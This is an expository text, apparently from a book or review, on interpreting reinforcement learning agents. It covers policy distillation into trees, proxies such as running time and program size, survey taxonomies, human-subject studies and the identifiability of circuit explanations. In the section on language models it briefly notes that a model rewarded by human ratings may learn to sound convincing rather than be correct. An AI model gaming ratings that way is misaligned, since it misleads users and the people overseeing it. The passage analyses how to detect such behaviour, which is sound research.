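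The auditor could also train a shallow tree to imitate the lender's decisions. The tree would look like one the lender might have used, but it would be a post-hoc explanation. The auditor would only need to query the lender's model to build it, and it could be wrong about that model.

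## Definitions and classifications for reinforcement learning agents

Errors matter more when a shallow tree imitates a reinforcement learning agent than when it imitates a lender's model. Misjudging one loan applicant doesn't affect the tree's judgment of the next, but a wrong step can lead to states that the agent would never have entered, where the tree has not learned what to do. Even without this effect, a tree that copies 99% of an agent's steps, with independent mistakes, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

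### What an agent adds

Most of the definitions above come from work on models that make one prediction at a time. They also apply to a policy if people examine one state at a time, and both corridor policies are easy to understand this way. One always steps right, and the other makes a single comparison, stepping left if the coin's cell number is lower than the agent's and right otherwise. A person can follow either rule by hand, and someone who has watched the training episodes can predict every step in those episodes.

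Those predictions don't reveal the agent's goal. With the coin always in cell 5, the agent only acts in cells 3 and 4. The corridor has 20 states in which the agent hasn't reached the coin, and the always-right and coin-seeking policies choose different actions in 10 of them. Someone who wrongly believes that the always-right agent seeks coins will therefore correctly predict all its steps in training, but only half of its steps in a test that gives the 20 states equal weight. If an experimenter puts the coin in cell 1, the agent's first step will show that the belief is wrong, because the agent will move away from the coin.

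An agent's actions help determine which states it visits, so any score averaged over those states depends on the policy as well as the explanation. This applies to δ, forward simulation and the accuracy of interchange interventions.

A person may not immediately see where a policy will take an agent, even when the policy is a simple rule. For example, if a policy moves right from cells 1 and 2 and left from cells 3 and 4, an agent that starts in cell 3 will move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

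Researchers can use the reward to measure how much an action matters. They usually do this with the action value Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. From cell 3, stepping right leads to a coin in cell 5 on the second step, so Q is 0.9. Stepping left first delays the coin until the fourth step, so Q is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Both policies have these values because both would step right after the detour.

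An agent also has a learning history that it partly caused, since its own actions helped determine which states it learned from.

There is often no known correct action for a single step, so researchers evaluate a readable version of an agent by comparing its actions with the agent's or by measuring its total reward. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists these as separate measures, called fidelity and decision performance. The two can conflict because a decision tree that plays better than the network it copies must sometimes act differently, which makes it a worse explanation of that network.

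Qing and colleagues found no agreed definition of explainable reinforcement learning, so they drew one from the literature. They define explainability as what enables people to understand an agent's decisions and outcomes, helps them predict its behaviour, and gives them explanations suited to users. This is close to Miller's definition, but adds outcomes. People can predict an agent's behaviour without understanding it, for example if they predict every training step correctly but are wrong about the agent's goal.

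### Readable policies, learned or copied

Developers can train a readable policy directly, as a tree, an equation, a set of logical rules or a short program. Trees are hard to train with gradient-based methods because a small change to a threshold often changes no action, so there is no gradient to use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes two solutions. Some researchers make each yes-or-no test gradual during training and restore the yes-or-no test afterwards, which loses some performance. Another method, CUSTARD, gives the agent extra actions for building a tree, such as choosing which feature to test, so that a neural network can do the learning and the result is still a tree.

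Instead of training a policy that is readable from the start, one can train an opaque network and distil it into a simpler, readable copy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works on the first approach and 34 on the second. Half of the copies are decision trees.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used distillation on a large scale. They call the original network the expert and the copy the student, and their general procedure works as follows:

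1. The expert acts in the environment, and the experimenters record the states it visits and the action it chooses in each.
2. They fit the student to these records, as they would fit any supervised model.
3. The student acts, which takes it to states of its own. The expert supplies the action it would have chosen in each of them.
4. The experimenters add these examples to the records, fit the student again, and repeat.

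Behaviour cloning stops after the second step, so the student never learns how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger runs the whole loop. Q-DAgger also gives each state s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total reward the expert can expect from s, so the weight is how much expected reward the expert would lose by taking the worst possible action there. In the corridor, the weight is 0.17 for cell 3 and 0.19 for cell 4. Q-DAgger needs an expert that has learned action values, which some common training methods don't produce.

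Kohler and colleagues compared DAgger with behaviour cloning on control tasks and simulated robots, and DAgger did better. On simple control tasks, the students almost always matched the experts they imitated. On the robots and Atari games, students trained with even the best imitation method fell short of the experts on average.

No version of the loop can recover behavior that never occurs in the environment. If the coin stays in cell 5, an expert that always moves right and an expert that seeks the coin both choose "right" in every state, so the best tree for either is a single instruction to step right. As an explanation of the coin-seeking network, this tree would match every action in training but misrepresent the network's goal. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that an imitator may not cope with new situations.

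### Reading time and program length

Kohler and colleagues wanted to compare different kinds of policy without asking people to read them. Earlier researchers had counted the nodes in a decision tree, although an agent uses only some of them to choose an action. Others had compared running times when one policy used fast array operations and the other ran one step at a time, so the difference in times partly reflected the software.

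They based their measures on Lipton's two ways of judging a model's size. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the entire policy.

To make these numbers comparable, they rewrote every student as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, which they call unfolding. For example, a linear policy for driving an underpowered car out of a valley becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each action, followed by comparisons to find the largest. Before unfolding, students of the same kind received nearly identical scores even when they differed greatly in size, which contradicts studies in which people found larger trees harder to understand.

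Kohler and colleagues took experts from a public collection and distilled them in 16 environments into four kinds of student: linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. At each branch, an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, while an ordinary tree compares a single feature. Counting the different sizes of tree and network, there were 15 types of student. This produced about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The Atari students received lists of objects and their properties instead of pixels, so their programs refer to things a person could name.

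On the control tasks, whether trees or networks ranked as more interpretable depended on the proxy. Trees were more interpretable when measured by time, but when measured by size, networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters. As Lipton had pointed out, a single decision uses only a small part of a large tree, whereas the program has to contain every question in the tree.

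The byte count only roughly measures the effort of reading. Python programmers normally indent each nested question by four more spaces, so part of a deep tree's size may be blank space. In the corridor, both proxies would favour the always-right policy because its program makes no comparison. That policy is indeed the simpler rule, but it misses the coin.

### Pong, a lunar lander and Seaquest

Kohler and colleagues then asked how much less reward readable policies earn. For each environment, they ran the highest-reward student of each kind for 100 new episodes. They counted a task as solved if the reward reached a set threshold.

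| Task | Numbers describing a state | Possible actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | 4 | A small network gave the best balance of reward and interpretability |
| Pong (hit a ball past an opponent) | 20 | 6 | A tree gave the best balance |
| Seaquest (command a submarine) | 180 | 18 | No student solved the game |

The results for LunarLander and Pong were the same with either proxy. In LunarLander, simpler policies earned as much as more complicated ones, up to a point. In Pong, only students above a minimum level of interpretability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. This finding applies only to the students, however. The score they required for solving Pong was no higher than that of an existing deep network, so an opaque policy can reach it too. The small networks may also have done worse because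 the default training settings suited trees better.

Seaquest fits the expectation that readable policies are harder to find when states are complicated. In a further analysis, the number of features in a state was the most useful attribute for predicting how interpretable the good policies would be, by either proxy. This is partly because a linear policy needs one weight for every pairing of a feature with an action, which makes 6 weights for the car in the valley and 3,240 for Seaquest.

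No kind of policy was best on every task. That supports Rudin's claim that readable models need not perform worse, but only for some tasks. It also means that developers can't choose trees for every task and expect the best performance.

### What the verification test covers

Kohler and colleagues checked their proxies by measuring how long a computer takes to verify a policy. A solver receives a range of states and a range of actions, and searches for a state in that range where the policy chooses one of those actions. For the lunar lander, someone might ask whether the policy ever pushes the craft downward when it is close to the ground. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the policy never pushes downward there. Being close to the ground is then a sufficient reason, in Barceló and colleagues' terms, for not pushing downward.

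Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each environment and reported verification times only for queries where the solver proved that no such state existed. These times fell exponentially as networks became more interpretable by either proxy, and they present this as support for their method.

The support is limited because Kohler and colleagues tested only neural networks. Verifying trees requires different software, whose running times would not be comparable with those for networks. The test indicates that simpler networks are quicker to verify, but it provides no evidence that the proxies correctly rank trees against networks. Random queries are also unlikely to match the dangers people care about, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover every risk is an open problem.

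### One step or a whole episode

A person who follows an agent through an episode has to apply its policy at every step, so Kohler and colleagues also added up the computing time over entire episodes. The trade-offs they had found between reward and interpretability didn't change, but they left open how to define such a measure, because episode length can depend on the policy.

If a measure of interpretability treats shorter episodes as easier to understand, its scores can rise or fall as a policy improves, depending on the task. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a certain height, so a better policy finishes sooner and would score as easier to understand. In CartPole, an agent earns reward for every step it keeps a pole upright, so a better policy lasts longer and would score as harder to understand. A CartPole policy that dropped the pole after ten steps would score as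 very easy to understand, despite performing badly.

Measuring one step at a time avoids this distortion, but it also gives a good score to the policy that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Adding up the time doesn't solve this, because it measures the effort of repeating a calculation, not of working out where the repetitions lead. Program size is also a difficult measure to use, because if a policy contains loops whose length depends on the state, its unfolded program will be longer at some steps than at others.

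### Three methods to classify

The attributes used for supervised models, such as local or global, also apply to agents, but they do not cover rewards and episodes. Several surveys have therefore proposed classification schemes for reinforcement learning. Three methods can be used to compare these schemes.

One interpretation method for reinforcement learning agents is tree distillation. The usual example is VIPER (2018), which trains decision trees on states chosen with the Q-DAgger weight.

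Trajectory summaries show people short clips of an agent's behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, also from 2018, chooses clips around states where the choice of action matters most:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a), V(s) equals that maximum, and the HIGHLIGHTS importance score is the same as the Q-DAgger weight. VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS then prioritize the same states, which VIPER uses to train a decision tree and HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose what to show people.

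The score can miss a failure. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 and the always-right agent is in cell 3. Whichever step it takes now, it will walk right afterwards and miss the coin, so with exact values both actions are worth 0 and the state has no importance. An agent whose learned values ignore the coin would instead rate the state as it did in training. Milani and colleagues also point out that such summaries favour extreme moments and don't show how the separate pieces of behaviour fit together.

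Reward decomposition requires a designer to split the reward into meaningful parts before training. The action values split in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here c runs over the types of reward. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, a researcher compares the two actions on each type. Suppose the corridor's designer also adds a penalty of 0.1 for every step, and that delay doesn't reduce rewards. If the agent is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 5, stepping right leads to a reward of 1 for the coin and a total step penalty of 0.2. Stepping left first leads to the same reward for the coin, but a total step penalty of 0.4. The agent's preference for stepping right therefore comes entirely from the step penalty. This explanation is correct for both policies, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

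When there are many types of reward, people may prefer a shorter explanation. Suppose that firing a lander's engine gains 5 for avoiding a crash and 2 for staying upright, but loses 3 for fuel and 1 for time. The gain from avoiding a crash outweighs the combined loss of 4, so a minimal sufficient explanation needs to include only that advantage.

### Three schemes

Milani and colleagues sort methods into three categories by the part of the agent's situation that they explain. Feature importance methods explain the immediate context of a single action and leave out plans. Learning process and decision process methods explain training experiences, rewards and the workings of the environment. They usually need extra information or learning during training, so people can't produce these explanations afterwards. Policy-level methods summarise long-term behaviour and omit details to stay short.

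Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. They instead sort methods into four categories, by whether they explain the agent's model, reward, states or task. The task category is for agents in which a high-level controller sets subgoals for low-level controllers.

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain, which can be the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of steps, or a particular action, and by how they explain it, for example with a readable copy, a summary or an expected outcome. The survey covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024.

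The table also includes Dot-to-Dot, a robot controller in which a high-level agent sets subgoals for a low-level one.

| Method | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distillation | Feature importance | Agent model | Policy, by a readable copy |
| Trajectory summaries | Policy level | State, though they also link summaries to the agent model | Policy, by a summary |
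| Reward decomposition | Learning process and decision process | Reward | Action, by its expected reward |
| Dot-to-Dot | Learning process and decision process | Task | Policy, by a readable hierarchy |

Milani and colleagues place tree distillation under feature importance because they treat it as a classification problem, with the state as input and the action as label. A tree does show which features led to each action. But it also describes the whole policy, and someone looking for such a description would not expect to find it in a category for explanations of single actions.

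Qing and colleagues' scheme also has overlaps. They list trees with a linear model at each leaf under both "agent model" and "state". They also group VIPER with "self-explainable" agents, even though it produces a tree that copies an existing network. That label is right only if the developer then runs the tree in place of the network.

Saulières's two questions are easier to apply because they keep the target of an explanation separate from its form. For example, HIGHLIGHTS shows sequences to explain the policy, so its target is the policy. The scheme also allows one paper to appear in two places. Some researchers calculate Shapley values for one action and then combine them over many states, and Saulières lists their work under both action and policy. This resembles Speith's advice to keep dimensions separate and allow several labels.

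None of the three schemes classifies methods by the range of situations their explanations cover. If the coin never moved, all three methods could give the same account of both corridor policies, and readers could not tell this from the methods' places in the table.

### Formal explanations over several steps

A sufficient reason can also be defined for an outcome several steps later. Let s be the starting state and F some of its features. F is a sufficient reason for an outcome within k steps if every starting state that agrees with s on F leads to the same outcome when the agent follows its policy.

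Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 5. The table gives the smallest sufficient reason for its first step and for collecting the coin within four steps.

| Policy | Reason for stepping right | Reason for collecting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | No facts needed | The coin is in cell 5 |
| Coin-seeking | The coin is in cell 5 | No facts needed |

The always-right agent succeeds only because of where the coin is, while the coin-seeking agent succeeds from any start. The explanation of the outcome shows the difference in goals because it covers every position the coin could have. As with the explanation of a single step, the difference would disappear if the explanation covered only situations from training.

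A researcher could instead give a separate sufficient reason for every action in an episode. That list would grow with the episode and leave out how each action leads to the next state. Explaining outcomes avoids both problems but requires knowing how the environment works. If the environment involves chance, the definition also has to specify whether the outcome must always follow or only with some minimum probability. With two possible next states at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps.

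Model checking can help with this kind of problem by testing whether a system satisfies a property written in a formal language that can refer to time, such as "the agent eventually collects the coin". In the corridor, the coin-seeking policy satisfies this property from every start, but for the always-right policy, a checker could return a counterexample with the coin in cell 1. When there are too many histories to check, statistical versions check a sample and give a confidence level for the result.

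Saulières describes a method by Boggess and colleagues that uses model checking to answer questions about a team of agents. A user proposes part of a plan, and the method checks whether a simplified model of the team's policy allows it. If the check fails, the method refines the model and repeats the check. If the check fails again, the user receives an explanation of what went wrong.

Other methods explain an episode that has already happened. EDGE trains a model to predict the final reward and uses it to identify the steps that mattered most, for instance in a lost game of Pong. Its results are estimates because they depend on this learned model. Some of Saulières's earlier work instead uses the environment's rules to find the actions that were most important for reaching a goal. Another method looks for an alternative sequence of actions and compares its reward with the agent's. Saulières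 found 13 works that explain particular sequences, compared with 88 on readable policies.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The reward often comes only at the end of an answer, for example from a program that checks a solution or from a model trained on people's preferences. If the model can use tools or talk with a user, the tool outputs and user messages also become part of the state.

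The definitions based on what people learn still apply, as long as the test concerns something worth predicting. Few people need to predict the next token, but a user may want to know whether the model will refuse a request or make up a reference. An experimenter can test predictions about whole answers like these and calculate δ from the errors.

Simulatability has little use for language models. Someone could in principle unfold one into a program and measure the program's size, but with billions of parameters, nobody could read the program or work through it. Tree distillation is also difficult, because the tree would need features that summarise the text, and these might leave out what the model uses. Concept-based models such as those of Barbiero and colleagues remain an option, but further training can change what a concept responds to, so developers would have to check the concepts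 again.

The queries of Barceló and colleagues also make sense for a single token, once the text is encoded as yes-or-no features. Their results give no reason to expect these queries to be easy, because the queries are already hard for much smaller kinds of network.

Causal abstraction applies to a language model regardless of how it was trained. For a single token, a researcher can use the same interchange interventions as before. Over a longer answer, the model may write an intermediate result and use it later, so part of the causal path runs through the text. An alignment map for the whole answer must therefore include some of the written tokens as well as internal activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition fits this case less well because it excludes explaining a system by reading its chain of thought, which for an agent is part of the state it acts on.

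Methods that depend on action values may not transfer directly. Kohler and colleagues note that PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers have also used for language models, doesn't compute them. HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition would need an additional model to estimate action values, and their explanations would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

As in the coin example, a model that earns reward when people rate its answers highly may learn either to be correct or to sound convincing. If the correct answer is also the most convincing one throughout training, both strategies produce the same text and earn the same reward. To tell them apart by behaviour, a researcher needs questions for which the convincing answer is wrong.

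## Do measures that leave people out track what people understand?

An explanation can be convincing without being useful. The direct way to find out whether people understand a model is to test them, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers have proposed measures that a computer can calculate instead: the number of features or rules, the running time, the size of the program, or the computation needed to answer a query.

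Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such proxies mainly once experiments on people have validated them. Kohler and colleagues point out that these experiments have limits too. Each one covers a particular group of users, application and definition of interpretability, so its results are hard to generalize even with many participants. Running time is at least the same for everyone who measures it on the same machine, but it may not track what people understand.

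Part of the dispute comes from using "understanding" for three different outcomes: predicting what a model will do, noticing when it is wrong, and feeling that it makes sense. Suppose someone reads the points table for the loan system with the hidden postcode penalty. They correctly predict every decision outside the penalised postcodes, and the decisions for six of the eight kinds of applicant inside them. Because the table is short and clear, they feel confident, but they do not know the penalty exists.

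### How rarely anyone checks

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those reported a human study, or 0.7% of the total. The keyword search will have missed some studies, and not every paper in the collection claims to help people. But even if the search missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be about 7%.

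### Fewer features and visible weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested two common beliefs about what makes a model easy to understand. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. They first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate.

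People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as a small one with too many bathrooms. The experimenters suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people.

In the pneumonia example, a person who could see how the model used asthma might have caught the problem. In this experiment, seeing the weights made people worse at a task that sounds similar, which gives a reason to doubt that transparency helps people catch errors in general. But the experiment does not test the pneumonia case. Its participants were not property experts, and they had to spot a bad prediction for one apartment. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of death is looking at a bad rule, and already knows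 enough medicine to find it odd.

Length is also a crude measure, since two rule sets of the same length can take quite different amounts of effort to apply. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply sets of if-then rules by hand. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same terms recurred. New concepts slowed people down most, followed by length, then repetition. A count of lines or bytes therefore leaves out new concepts, the factor with the largest effect.

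### Tests on people can be proxies too

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of testing explanations on people. In one, participants predicted what an AI system would decide about the fat content of a meal. In the other, they made the decision themselves with the system's help. Results on the first task did not predict results on the second. On the second task, people's opinions of the system also did not predict how well they did with it.

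*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) similarly found that, in tests of forward and counterfactual simulation, people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them work out what the model would do.

A human study therefore does not necessarily show what people understand. Asking people whether they understand is quick, but this evidence suggests that their answers are a poor guide to what they can do. Most of the evidence from human studies of reinforcement learning policies consists of such answers.

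### Opinions about policies

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained decision trees to drive simulated cars. Each branch of a tree tests one feature, and each leaf holds a short linear formula that sets the steering or acceleration. In a study, 34 participants rated the trees as easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks.

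These ratings match the common view of trees, but they don't establish what people were responding to. The trees in the paper had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than its deep-learning baselines, so a tree may look clearer than a network because of its shape, its size or both. An experimenter would need to include large trees and small networks to separate the effects of shape and size.

The paper also gives an example of what a size measure can miss. When a tree's tests are gradual, as in some training methods, every leaf contributes to the output. Paleja and colleagues do not consider such a tree interpretable, but it has as many branches and leaves as the ordinary tree derived from it, so a count of nodes would give both the same score.

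Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared four policy formats. Their own method, INTERPRETER, turns a network into a short Python program of nested if-else statements. The other three methods were NUDGE, which produces rules in first-order logic; SCoBots, which produces rules about objects on the screen; and INSIGHT, which produces equations that a language model then explains in words. They showed 19 machine learning practitioners a policy for Pong from each method and asked for three ratings:

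- **explainability:** how well one can detect the importance of each input;
- **interpretability:** how well one can see how the policy uses each element to choose an action;
- **trust:** how well one can check that the agent chooses the right action for the right reasons.

INTERPRETER scored highest on all three ratings, with NUDGE second. The ratings are opinions from a small group of specialists, collected by the inventors of INTERPRETER, who call the study limited and want to repeat it with people outside the field. The third rating is the most doubtful because people only reported whether they could check an agent's reasons, and the experimenters could have tested this by having them try.

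In the original Pong, the opponent's vertical position is 99.9% correlated with the ball's, so an agent can learn to follow the opponent instead of the ball. One of the six tests in the INTERPRETER program for Pong used the opponent's position. When Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the ball's, the program played as well as before, and it no longer did worse in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This shows that someone who knows about this fault can repair it in a readable program. But earlier research had already described the fault, so the repair doesn't show that a reader would discover it.

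Asking people to edit a program could test whether they understand it. In Seaquest, the game's instructions tell the player to rescue divers, but the agent gets no reward for bringing them to the surface. The researchers added one line to a program so that the submarine goes up once it has a diver on board. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. An experimenter could give volunteers the original program, ask them to make this change, and count how many succeed.

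### Following a tree by hand

Two papers measured how well people could tell what a policy would do. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) both extend SILVER, a method that uses Shapley values to help turn a network's policy into a readable one. Participants saw game states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The experimenters recorded their answers and response times over four trials, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

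The descriptions of the two studies are nearly identical, except that the SILVER paper reports 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning and the ReShap paper reports 50 participants. The questions in the ReShap paper also seem to be about SILVER's tree. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but ReShap's tree begins with feature 13, and its worked example has values between 0 and about 12. SILVER's tree splits on features 12, 4 and 2, with thresholds in the thousands, and gives a definite answer to the second question, action 7. It is therefore safer to treat the two studies as one line of work than as a result and its replication.

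The test measures simulatability directly but narrowly. The 16 features are unnamed outputs of a neural network that compresses the screen image. A participant checks whether one number is larger than another, takes the left or right branch, and repeats this until reaching an action. Someone could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. Because the test used only one tree and no other format, the results also can't show whether trees are easier to follow than other formats.

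A correct answer about the tree may also be wrong about the agent. In the ReShap experiments on LunarLander, one tree chose the same action as the network it copied in 78% of states, so a person who followed that tree perfectly would mispredict the network in the other 22%. Qian and colleagues also print their trees cut to three levels for readability, but calculate fidelity and reward from the full trees, so those scores don't apply to the printed versions.

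Both papers credit the action-prediction test to Kohler and colleagues. However, the March 2025 version of that paper reports no experiment on people.

### What the run-time proxy has to support it

Kohler and colleagues instead compared their proxies with older user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The ranking by running time fits these studies. The ranking by program size, which can favour networks, fits Lipton's remark that compact networks could be considered more transparent than deep trees. Because each ranking was compared with a different expectation, almost any outcome would have counted as agreement. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the proxies.

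Running time also depends on things a reader wouldn't notice. In the 2024 paper, INTERPRETER's programs took 79 microseconds on average to choose an action. The same kind of tree took 236 microseconds in a standard software library, and the original networks took 466. Most of the threefold difference between the two versions of the tree must come from the software, since a person would follow nearly the same questions in either. The 2025 paper removes this distortion by unfolding every policy, but that doesn't show that the remaining running time measures human effort.

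Experiments on people give even less support for measuring understanding by how much computation it takes to answer queries. That measure would fail for the reason with 5,000 features, which is easy to compute but would be hard for a person to understand.

### Language models as readers

A language model can process thousands of explanations, which makes it an attractive substitute for volunteers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had one model describe a policy's program in words and another rebuild the program from the description. The score is higher the more closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original. Programs for a strategy game scored higher than deliberately obscured versions of the same programs. This is a sensible first check, but almost any reader would find obscured code harder,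 so it gives little evidence that the score can rank programs that differ less in how hard they are to understand.

Comparisons with people are more informative. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations, replacing the participants with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they agreed with people depended on the model and on settings such as its memory. Without human results to compare against, a researcher would not know which model or settings to trust.

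Another problem, which Kohler and colleagues suspect, is that a language model explaining equations for playing a game may rely more on prior knowledge of the game than on the equations. The model might describe the corridor agent that always moves right as looking for the coin, because agents in coin games usually do that. People make this mistake too, but not necessarily as often or for the same programs.

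Language models can also produce explanations that sound better than they are. Qian and colleagues used one to describe their trees. In one example, the path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree ended at a leaf with 76,141 training states, and the network had chosen action 7 in about 99.7% of them. The written explanation presented this as the agent's high certainty about the situation. The figure only shows how often the network chose action 7 in states that reach that leaf, not how strongly it favoured that action in any of them.

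More capable language models will not necessarily be better substitutes for human readers. People find long programs hard because they lose their place, forget intermediate results and give up. A model that can trace a thousand branches without a mistake will rate a huge tree as fully readable. The scores that Singh and colleagues gave their self-describing models are a good measure for AI readers, as they intended, but such scores may become less useful for judging human limits as the AI readers improve.

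### Which measure goes with which outcome

The table sets out what the experiments above support. A dash means that none of them tested the combination.

| Measure | Predicting the model | Noticing its mistakes | Feeling of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few features | Better when people also see the weights | – | – |
| Short rules | Quicker to apply, though new concepts matter more | – | – |
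| Visible weights | Better when the model has few features | Worse for large mistakes on unusual cases | – |
| Short running time | – | – | Same ranking as people's ratings of trees over networks |
| Small program | – | – | Can contradict those ratings |
| Low query cost | – | – | – |
| People's own ratings | Did not predict it | – | The outcome itself |

Model size is the best-supported substitute for tests with people, but only for prediction, and only among models of the same kind. The column for mistakes has just one entry, which is unfavourable. Yet people wanted interpretability mainly to notice what the formal objective left out. For now, those who insist on tests with people have the stronger case on noticing mistakes, although few of them have run the right test for it either.

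### An experiment that could decide it

Kohler and colleagues' collection of about 40,000 policies would be a good starting point. Experimenters could draw about a hundred policies from it, in pairs that earn similar rewards but in which one policy runs faster and the other is a smaller program, such as a large tree and a small network. They would then give half of the policies a fault that does no harm under training conditions, such as relying on the opponent's position in Pong.

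They would assign readers to policies at random, with a control group that sees only recordings of the agent. Each reader would predict the agent's actions in states from training and in new ones, say whether the policy has a fault and where, and then rate how well they understood the policy. Language models would do the same tasks. The number of policies matters as much as the number of readers, because comparing four formats gives only four points to test a proxy against, however many readers rate them.

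Before collecting any answers, the researchers would publish each proxy's ranking of the policies. A proxy could replace people for one of the three outcomes if its ranking matched the one from people's results, both within a format and between formats. If running time matched the ranking from people's predictions but not the ranking from the faults they found, developers could use it to choose a policy that people can follow, but would still need human readers to test whether people can catch its mistakes.

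## Does a network have one correct interpretation?

Tests on readers can show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether it is the only one that fits the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often write about "the circuit" behind a behaviour, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's ideal explanation is unique. If many incompatible explanations pass the same tests, it is unclear which one "the mechanism" refers to. When they all have the top faithfulness score, an engineer deciding which unit to change needs some other reason to prefer one.

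Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the term to explanations and ask whether the criteria used in interpretability research single out one explanation of a trained network. This differs from the problem of many equally accurate models because the network is fixed and only the explanations vary.

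### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues test two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, then work out what each unit in that part computes. In the algorithm-first strategy, they propose an algorithm, then look for groups of units that match its variables under interchange interventions.

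The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. The main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three units each. For the circuit-first strategy, the researchers tried every possible circuit and kept those that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into 0s and 1s. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two algorithms in this network. They kept the mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap, and found such mappings for both algorithms.

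| Networks | Circuit-first | Algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|
| Main XOR example | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations | 159 mappings for two algorithms |
| Another XOR network of the same size | 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations | 4 of 56 algorithms had a perfect mapping |
| Many networks with 2 units per hidden layer | median of 38 interpretations | median of 8 mappings |
| Many networks with 5 units per hidden layer | median of 910,000 interpretations | median of 3,700 mappings |

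The circuit-first medians are underestimates because for those networks, the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. A network with little spare capacity may therefore have fewer explanations. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that each reproduce the whole network's answers when joined to the intact earlier layers. The problem therefore isn't confined to networks with two inputs. But the layers they searched had only three units each, so the result is only weak evidence of how many explanations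 the larger layers have.

### Where the extra explanations come from

One circuit in the second XOR network has 24 interpretations. Each unit in its first layer has three levels of activation: highest when neither input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. Since the explanation allows only 0 and 1, someone has to choose whether to count the middle level as 1, like the highest, or as 0, like the lowest. The unit computes "not both" if the middle level counts as 1 and "neither" if it counts as 0.

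XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one unit of each kind. Twelve interpretations assign "not both" to one unit and "neither" to the other, and the remaining twelve reverse the roles. Each label roughly describes a unit that responds to how many inputs are on, so the two groups are less incompatible than they look. Allowing a variable with three values would remove this particular conflict.

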